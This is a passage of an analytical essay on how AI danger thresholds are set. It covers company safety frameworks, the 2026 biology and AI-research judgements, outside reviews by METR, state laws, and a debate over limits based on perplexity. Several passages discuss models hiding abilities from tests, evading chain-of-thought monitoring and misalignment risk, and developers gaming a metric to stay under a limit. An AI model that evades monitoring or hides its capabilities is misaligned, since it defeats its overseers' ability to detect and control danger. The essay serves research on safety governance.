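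Machine translation has also been useful to a single organisation before it was good enough for general use. In 2005, for example, US Central Command used it to sort Arabic documents. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay leaves out military AI, so it does not cover cases like this.

They could reply that an attacker needs power as well as capability. Someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can restrict access to some of these. These obstacles make an attack less likely, but they don't ensure that its effects would be gradual.

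Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will improve itself at an ever faster rate, but they accept that this one sudden change could happen and want early warning systems for it. They object to using AGI as the warning sign, because AI could reach general ability without being close to improving itself, or the reverse. This objection is much weaker against a milestone for one specific dangerous ability, where evaluators can describe who might use it and what harm they could do.

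## How are danger thresholds for frontier AI systems set today?

Frontier AI companies set most danger thresholds themselves. They also choose the tests and judge whether their own models have crossed the thresholds. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (in force since July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version). All three cover biological weapons and automated AI research.

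### What the thresholds say

| Company | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Higher: it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its speed, plausibly because of automation. |
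| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people. | High: the model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: it automates AI research fully, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. |
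| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale. | AI progress speeds up substantially, or the model can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a similar cost. |

Testers can only judge how much a model helps by comparing it with what people could do without it. For Anthropic's higher biology threshold, the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For OpenAI's lower biology threshold, it is the tools available in 2021. If testers instead compared each model with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any one of them looking significant.

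Anthropic defines its higher biology threshold in terms of a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The team's weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But no test score corresponds to being able to "functionally substitute" for such a specialist, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. GALE's teams, by contrast, knew their metric and pass mark before they started.

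The threshold for AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress, relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. For example, if AI systems become 9 times more effective in a normal year, through more computing power and better algorithms, doubling that rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, making them 9 × 9, or 81, times more effective.

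The second comparison makes a large difference. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain each year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. At the slower pace, a ninefold gain would take two years, so the tools would have doubled the rate. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because progress is no faster than before and might continue at the same pace. The threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and a model could do half the work of AI research without reaching it.

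### What counts as evidence, and what follows

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, specified tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. It did this because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower biology threshold. OpenAI applied a similar standard in 2026, when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model. It had rated earlier models High.

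OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a system that reaches High capability, and also during development for one that reaches Critical capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones.

Anthropic's safeguards for its lower biology threshold include security measures against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. At the higher threshold, it plans to extend this protection to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. If a model crosses the AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work and have an outside expert review its published risk assessment.

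None of these steps is an unconditional pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace. It now promises delays only for models that have crossed the AI research threshold, and only when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it does not yet match.

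### Thresholds that changed as models improved

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought those abilities needed stronger safeguards.

The AI research threshold has moved further. In March 2025 Anthropic had two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. By February 2026 the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6 described most of the automated tests in this area as saturated. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The current policy has no entry-level threshold.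 Anthropic revised the remaining threshold in April and July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic also changed its higher biology threshold shortly before a difficult judgment about a new model. In 2025 the threshold covered models that could substantially uplift, or boost, the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic adopted wording that requires a model to substitute for scarce experts. In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the 2025 wording, that assessment would have nearly amounted to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, although a well-resourced group is not necessarily a state programme.

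Anthropic says the May revision more closely matches the threat it is worried about. That may well be true, since speeding up a capable team is less alarming than giving it an expert it could never have hired. The company also publishes its old policies and marked-up comparisons, so outsiders can see what changed. DARPA also changed GALE's rules partway through, but it made them stricter. It was also not one of the teams taking the test, whereas Anthropic rewrites thresholds that its own products have to stay below.

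OpenAI has also narrowed its framework. In April 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework and into other company policies, and listed self-replication among the risks for which it was still developing tests.

### The biology judgements on Claude in 2026

Anthropic calls its lower biology threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. Mythos 5 was in the CB-1 category by June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, put Opus 5.5 in CB-1 too. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

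Once a model is in the CB-1 category, tests of whether it can help a beginner no longer affect the decision. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of the judgement on Mythos 5.1, explains that the assessment therefore focuses on whether models can replace or speed up experts. The newest automated test it found was an RNA design task, which first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, two days after the CB-2 threshold changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also lists a test of how well models predict whether the protein shells of AAV, a virus commonly used in gene therapy, will package their contents effectively. Anthropic combines these tests with exercises in which people work with the model.

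The Mythos 5.1 card describes a saturated test from another area, a simulated influence campaign. A version of the model without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. The second reason is sound, since a model that persuades simulated people may not persuade real ones. Saturation is a weaker reason, because a saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold if the threshold was set at the right level.

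Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2, released in November, had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's description of an exercise in which participants used the model for 16 hours. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other concerned rare earths. Graders then scored the reports.

| Measure | Result with Mythos 5.2 |
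|---|---|
| Time to reproduce the reports without the model, by the graders' estimate | 15 working days (8.4 for Opus 5.5) |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

If a working day is eight hours, the participants did 15 days' work in two, a speed-up of about 7.5 times. The speed-up for Opus 5.5 would be about 4.2 times if its users had the same 16 hours. The graders and the participants were guessing how the work would have gone without the model, and such guesses are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it.

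The low feasibility scores are the best argument for Anthropic's decision, because a model whose plans rarely work is a poor substitute for a world-leading specialist. The model also cited literature that was only superficially relevant and exaggerated how new its minor variations on existing work were. Even so, a large speed-up would have mattered more under the 2025 wording, which was about uplift and did not require the model to replace anyone.

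Mowshowitz agrees that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but he asks what number would have changed the decision. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether a feasibility score of 4 or 7 out of 10 would count as crossing it. He also doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

A wrong judgement would matter less if safeguards were already in place, and to some extent they are. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced for Claude Fable 5, which resemble those it plans for models above CB-2. It also sells its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with strong biology safeguards in Fable, which anyone can use, and looser ones in Mythos, which organisations must apply to use.

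These safeguards also block legitimate work. In August, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for both medicine and weapons.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

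Hong and colleagues tested the lower threshold more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to have either access to AI models or only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material.

Of the novices with AI models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without. The novices with models did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

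The trial found no significant benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. When the researchers combined the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation had the same weakness.

The trial is still better evidence of what beginners could do in mid-2025 than any written exam for a model. A model may be able to describe every step of a procedure while its user contaminates the cells or asks the wrong question. But the trial was slow. Participants used models from the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones had replaced them by the time the results appeared. The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams with scientific training.

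### How test conditions change a score

A test result depends on the setup as well as the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, so which model ranks higher depends on which Astra score one uses.

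Both Astra scores can be correct. The standard setup gives a fairer comparison between companies, while the adapted one better shows what the model can do with suitable tools. The adapted score matters more for a danger threshold, because an attacker can adapt the setup too. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability and the threshold were 80%, a tester who used only the standard setup would wrongly report that Astra was below it.

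Anthropic's first policy set a minimum effort for elicitation, equal to 1% of the computing power used in training, and a safety margin that assumed a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company replaced both with a general requirement to match the effort expected of an attacker, which is more sensible in principle but harder for outsiders to check. In the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise, teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools that were not necessarily caused by the model, so their results may understate what a better-equipped team could achieve.

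### Outside reviewers

The evaluation group METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release. It had access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anthropic described the findings from external testing as consistent with its own judgement on AI research, but METR (2026) called its evaluation preliminary and wrote that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". METR received no payment, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

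In October METR published a more searching *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section, which takes up much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, argues that models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' wishes. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards and mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

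METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had seen examples that the public version left out, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. ALPAC had a similar advantage in 1966, when it could examine the government's costs and delays as well as the translations.

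Outside estimates can also cast doubt on a company's judgement about a threshold. In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the AI research threshold. The two findings may not be comparable, since Anthropic's policy distinguishes between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling the rate of progress. But METR's estimate is too close to 2 for anyone to be confident about whether the company has crossed the threshold.

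### What the law fixes

Governments have mostly built on the companies' frameworks, and GovAI notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act do this. These laws specify who must have a framework and what it must cover, but let developers set the capability thresholds.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves to developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of safety incidents within 15 days | Which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them, and which safeguards are enough |
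| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A published framework from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours | The same choices |
| EU code of practice, which companies may sign to show compliance with the AI Act | Four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Where to set the measurable risk tiers that the code requires, and how much risk to accept |

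SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a threshold for consequences but does not specify what a model must be able to do to create such a risk. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" more loosely in its own policy and addresses the legal definition in a separate compliance document.

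This arrangement lets developers update their tests without waiting for a legislature, which is useful when a test can become saturated within months. But two companies can also set quite different thresholds for the same danger and both obey the law. In New York, a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

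### The call for international red lines

The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 that would have strong enforcement and build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary commitments. More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, supported the call at its launch during the UN General Assembly. The red lines it suggested included systems that copy themselves without human approval and AI control of nuclear weapons.

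By early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement. The voluntary commitments it was supposed to build on have also changed. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold for self-replication, but its current policy does not, and neither does OpenAI's 2025 framework.

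## Could one number serve as a limit on AI development?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits their models would not cross until people could better understand and monitor the models. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. A computer can calculate perplexity, whereas people have to interpret the thresholds in company frameworks, which contain phrases such as "significantly help" and "functionally substitute".

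### What perplexity measures

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. To find out how well it has learned, testers give it new text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

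perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the loss is −ln(0.01) ÷ 4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.16. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Loss is also called log-perplexity, so it is easily confused with perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives OpenAI's perplexity scores as 0.99 and lower, but perplexity can't be below 1. The figures are losses, and a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

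Fred Jelinek, Robert Mercer and two colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure the difficulty of a speech recognition task. The task is easier when only a few words could plausibly come next. Mercer later worked on Candide, IBM's statistical translation system, whose language model also predicted the next word in English sentences. IBM researchers also developed BLEU.

### What Pachocki proposed

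Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. He expects surprising new abilities to come mainly from better predictors, so he thinks perplexity could be a shared benchmark for general intelligence. He published OpenAI's figures to start the discussion, although competitors can see from them where the company stands.

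The table combines figures from two summaries of the essay, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The perplexities assume natural logarithms.

| Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, with fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
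| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects but cannot name |

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own source code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Falling from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take five or six months at the faster rate and roughly three to four years at the slower rate.

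Less than a year of data is a weak basis for a forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but thinks it is possible. He also notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. They would then set further limits in the same way. Pachocki's example of a condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models and challenge one another's safety arguments by the time anyone first uses them.

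Pachocki proposes limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" rather than perplexity alone, but he doesn't say where the first limit should be. He accepts that nobody may be testing for the abilities that appear next. He also expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to keep getting less reliable, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. Written reasoning does not lower perplexity, he notes, so the measure leaves out whatever a model gains by reasoning at length.

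OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

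The main alternative is a limit on the computing power used in training. Perplexity has the advantage that it would reflect gains from more efficient training methods, which let a developer build a stronger model with the same computing power. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around.

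The condition for passing a limit may be harder to agree on than the limit itself. In a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to go further. He also points out that researchers would keep finding better methods while a limit was in force, so a much stronger model could follow quickly if someone stole those methods or abandoned the agreement.

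### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the essay and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three objections to using it as a limit.

His first objection is that loss misses what models learn later. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach models skills such as solving science problems and writing working code. To show how much this can add, Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Faisal reports these figures:

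| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

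Kaplan concludes that a low loss usually shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak. A limit is supposed to guarantee that the models it permits are not too capable, and a limit based on loss can't do this because it would permit models with a high loss.

Outsiders cannot easily check scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the online note *Epoch AI*.

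However, the public index supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss did not start to fall faster until almost two years later. The comparison is inexact because the index covers many companies, but Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's own data similarly. He finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

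Loss may be more informative now than it was in those years, since pretraining has begun to improve quickly again. But an agreement would have to last through periods of both fast and slow improvement in pretraining, and nobody can be sure which comes next.

### How a developer could stay within the limit

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the number worse without making the model worse. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his view that changes to the training method could do this at almost no cost. For example, a developer could leave most programming text out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards. The pretrained model would then do badly on a test made of source code, such as OpenAI's, but the finished model might program just as well.

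A developer could also exploit the way perplexity combines accuracy with confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers questions with two possible answers and is always equally confident. If a is the share of answers it gets right and c is the probability it gives to its chosen answer, then

loss = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

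Two made-up models show the effect:

| Model | Correct answers | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 0.70 |

Model B is more accurate but has the higher loss, because it assigns nearly all the probability to its answers even when they are wrong. A rule against losses below 0.6 would stop A and allow B. Pretraining penalizes such overconfidence, so a gap this large is unlikely to arise by accident on text similar to the training data. Veličković and colleagues found that changing the type of data was a major cause of misleading comparisons. A developer trying to avoid a limit could also create the gap deliberately.

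Davidmanheim thinks pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible metrics, unless a developer sabotages its model on the test data. That may be true when companies use the metric to show off their progress, but a limit would give them a reason to attempt that sabotage.

### Would a limit push developers towards riskier training?

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

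Better pretraining may also make chain-of-thought monitors less useful, because they can only check reasoning that a model writes down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning.

This gives Pachocki's proposal a stronger rationale than "model IQ" does. If the first limit is meant to last until people can replace chain-of-thought monitors, it makes sense to limit something that appears to weaken them. But the evidence is a correlation, and draganover notes that changes to a model's architecture can also increase how much work it does without written reasoning. Developers would therefore do better to also measure directly how much a model can do without it.

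Kaplan would add three measures to loss:

- the model's overall capability after all its training, using something like the Epoch index;
- its ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

He also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories and check figures for models the public cannot use. He would combine the measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that laboratories wait a set number of days before using a newly trained frontier model for their own AI research.

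These additions would distinguish GPT-4o from o3, but they are harder to measure than loss. Benchmarks can saturate, and a model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability during a test. Anthropic and METR have produced estimates of AI's effect on research that are difficult to reconcile.

### Comparing numbers from different laboratories

A shared limit also needs a unit that is comparable across models. Loss per token is not comparable, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. The second model would appear to have fallen below Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70, although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

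Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day the essay appeared, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this would not be hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models in the example the same score.

The choice of text is harder to settle. Each company currently measures loss on its own data, so, according to Kaplan, only the shapes of the curves are comparable. If everyone measured loss on OpenAI's source code, models trained on similar code might score better. A public text would let anyone repeat the measurement, but developers could train on it or deliberately avoid it.

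### What perplexity has in common with BLEU

The history of BLEU suggests how a limit based on loss might go wrong, though this parallel is inferred from the two records and has not been established.

| | BLEU | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and good for | Checking whether a change improved a translation system | Checking whether a change improved pretraining, and forecasting a model's strength |
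| Change that weakened its link to quality | From systems that reused phrases to neural ones that reword more freely | From relying on pretraining to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning |
| Who controls the test data | Often an outside body, such as NIST or WMT | The developer |

BLEU and loss both work best when researchers compare two versions of the same system. BLEU became harder to interpret when developers compared systems that chose their words in different ways. The same happened to loss when OpenAI began to train some models much more heavily after pretraining. Neither formula changed, so no one could have told from the score alone that it had become less informative.

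Both measures also average over a whole text, which can hide a serious mistake. BLEU drops very little when a translation omits "not". Veličković and colleagues prove a similar result for a common class of language models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model copies one long enough string correctly and with near certainty, it gets another string of the same length wrong with a loss close to zero. For example, if a model is certain of 999 symbols and gives the correct last symbol a probability of only 1%, its average loss is about 0.005.

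Loss does not yet have the kind of independent testing that machine translation had. Anyone with a machine translation and a reference can calculate BLEU, and NIST could score GALE's teams from the translations they submitted. To calculate loss, a tester needs the probabilities that a model assigned before its later training. Companies rarely give outsiders access to a model at that stage, so an inspector would need the developer's cooperation.

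The incentives also differ. Translation teams wanted high BLEU scores, which required matching the wording of a translation they had not seen. A company close to a loss limit would want a worse score, which is much easier to produce. BLEU may have become more trustworthy once few developers were training systems to raise it. Loss has so far been mainly a research tool, so an agreement to limit it would give companies their first strong reason to distort it.

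Loss is a better measure than BLEU in one respect. A wrong translation can score well on BLEU by sharing words with the reference, but a model can hardly reach a very low loss on varied text it has not seen without being good at predicting text. Other companies can therefore take a developer's report that its model has crossed the limit seriously, though they have less reason to trust a report that a model is still short of it.

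## How should a capability threshold be designed in the light of this history?

A capability threshold needs both a named harm and a test that people can carry out. Perplexity is easy to calculate but only loosely connected with danger, while phrases such as "significantly help" describe the danger more directly but are hard to test. The history of machine translation suggests eight choices that designers should make before anyone runs the test.

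Suppose a regulator fears that AI models will let amateurs shut down hospitals by attacking their computer networks. The figures in this example are invented, but companies and governments face the same choices.

### Name the harm

The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to test for common sense, but its designers ended up doubting that the systems that passed it had any. A threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities" could fail in the same way. A model might cross it by being excellent at finding flaws in software and still be little use to an amateur attacking a hospital.

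Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, recommend starting from the expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The regulator estimates that amateurs attack hospitals 500 times a year and that almost none of the attacks succeed. It decides that five AI-assisted shutdowns a year would be intolerable. The limit on each attack's chance of success is then 5 ÷ 500, or 1%. If the model's availability also led amateurs to make twice as many attempts, the limit would fall to 0.5%.

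Companies do not usually work this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to those figures. Careless wording can also set a threshold lower than intended. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 admission that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave the help described in its higher biology threshold. Anthropic added that it would probably revise the wording.

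The formula's inputs may be very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Even so, a critic of the hospital threshold can say whether the mistake lies in the 500 attempts or the five shutdowns, whereas people who disagree about whether a threshold worded with "significantly" has been met may not be able to identify the source of their disagreement.

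### Choose a task that informs either way

When Davis tested translation programs on French pronouns, a wrong *ils* did not prove that a program lacked common sense, because it might have used the masculine by default. Both success and failure on a good task should change a tester's mind about whether the program has the capability.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how informative a test result is by comparing how often dangerous and safe models would produce it. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones would pass a written exam on hacking. A pass would multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from it.

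Now suppose that 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would break into a replica of a hospital network within a week of attacks. A break-in multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, and a week without one divides them by nine. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts on an ordinary benchmark, and a safe one half as often, then by Kaur's calculation one unsuccessful week is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers.

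The regulator therefore chooses the replica. The model gets one instruction, to shut down the patient records system, and works without human help. If it succeeds, an amateur could presumably get the same result by typing the same instruction. If it fails, an amateur working with it might still succeed by supplying the one idea it lacked, so the regulator adds a smaller trial in which amateurs work with the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run several human trials on scientific tasks. It finds them slow and expensive but easy to interpret, whereas the results of cheap automated question sets can be hard to interpret.

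The lab should also record how far each attack gets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares models on the institute's simulated company network, which divides an attack into 32 steps. If most attacks on the hospital replica stop at the same early step because a tool has crashed, the lab should repair the tool and start again, since those attacks are not evidence of a weak model.

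### Use unseen and hard material

The 1954 demonstration used only sentences that its designers had chosen in advance. A developer that has seen the hospital replicas could likewise train its model on how to get into them, or train it to fail on them. Even an honest developer might accidentally include a published replica in training data collected from the web.

Accidental exposure of the test material does less damage to a capability threshold than to a leaderboard, because a model that remembers the answers looks more capable than it is, and the likely result is a false alarm. Unrealistic material is more worrying because it can produce false reassurance. The replicas must be hard enough that a weak model fails, but no harder than the hospitals attackers would face.

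Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. They recommend defining the full range of tasks and then using random or stratified sampling to draw from all parts of it. The regulator could draw 300 hospitals at random and build a replica of each, including its old software and badly chosen passwords. That would cost far more than buying one standard practice network, but a result from one network would be weak evidence about the other hospitals.

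### Fix the human comparison and the judges

Microsoft's 2018 claim of parity did not hold when researchers tested it again with different judges and texts. Läubli and colleagues concluded that tests of parity should have professional translators judge whole documents, using texts originally written in the source language. They also advised against editing the human translation heavily for fluency, because this can make it less accurate and so easier for a machine to match.

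Other fields of AI often leave out the comparison with human performance. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 52 gave no human result.

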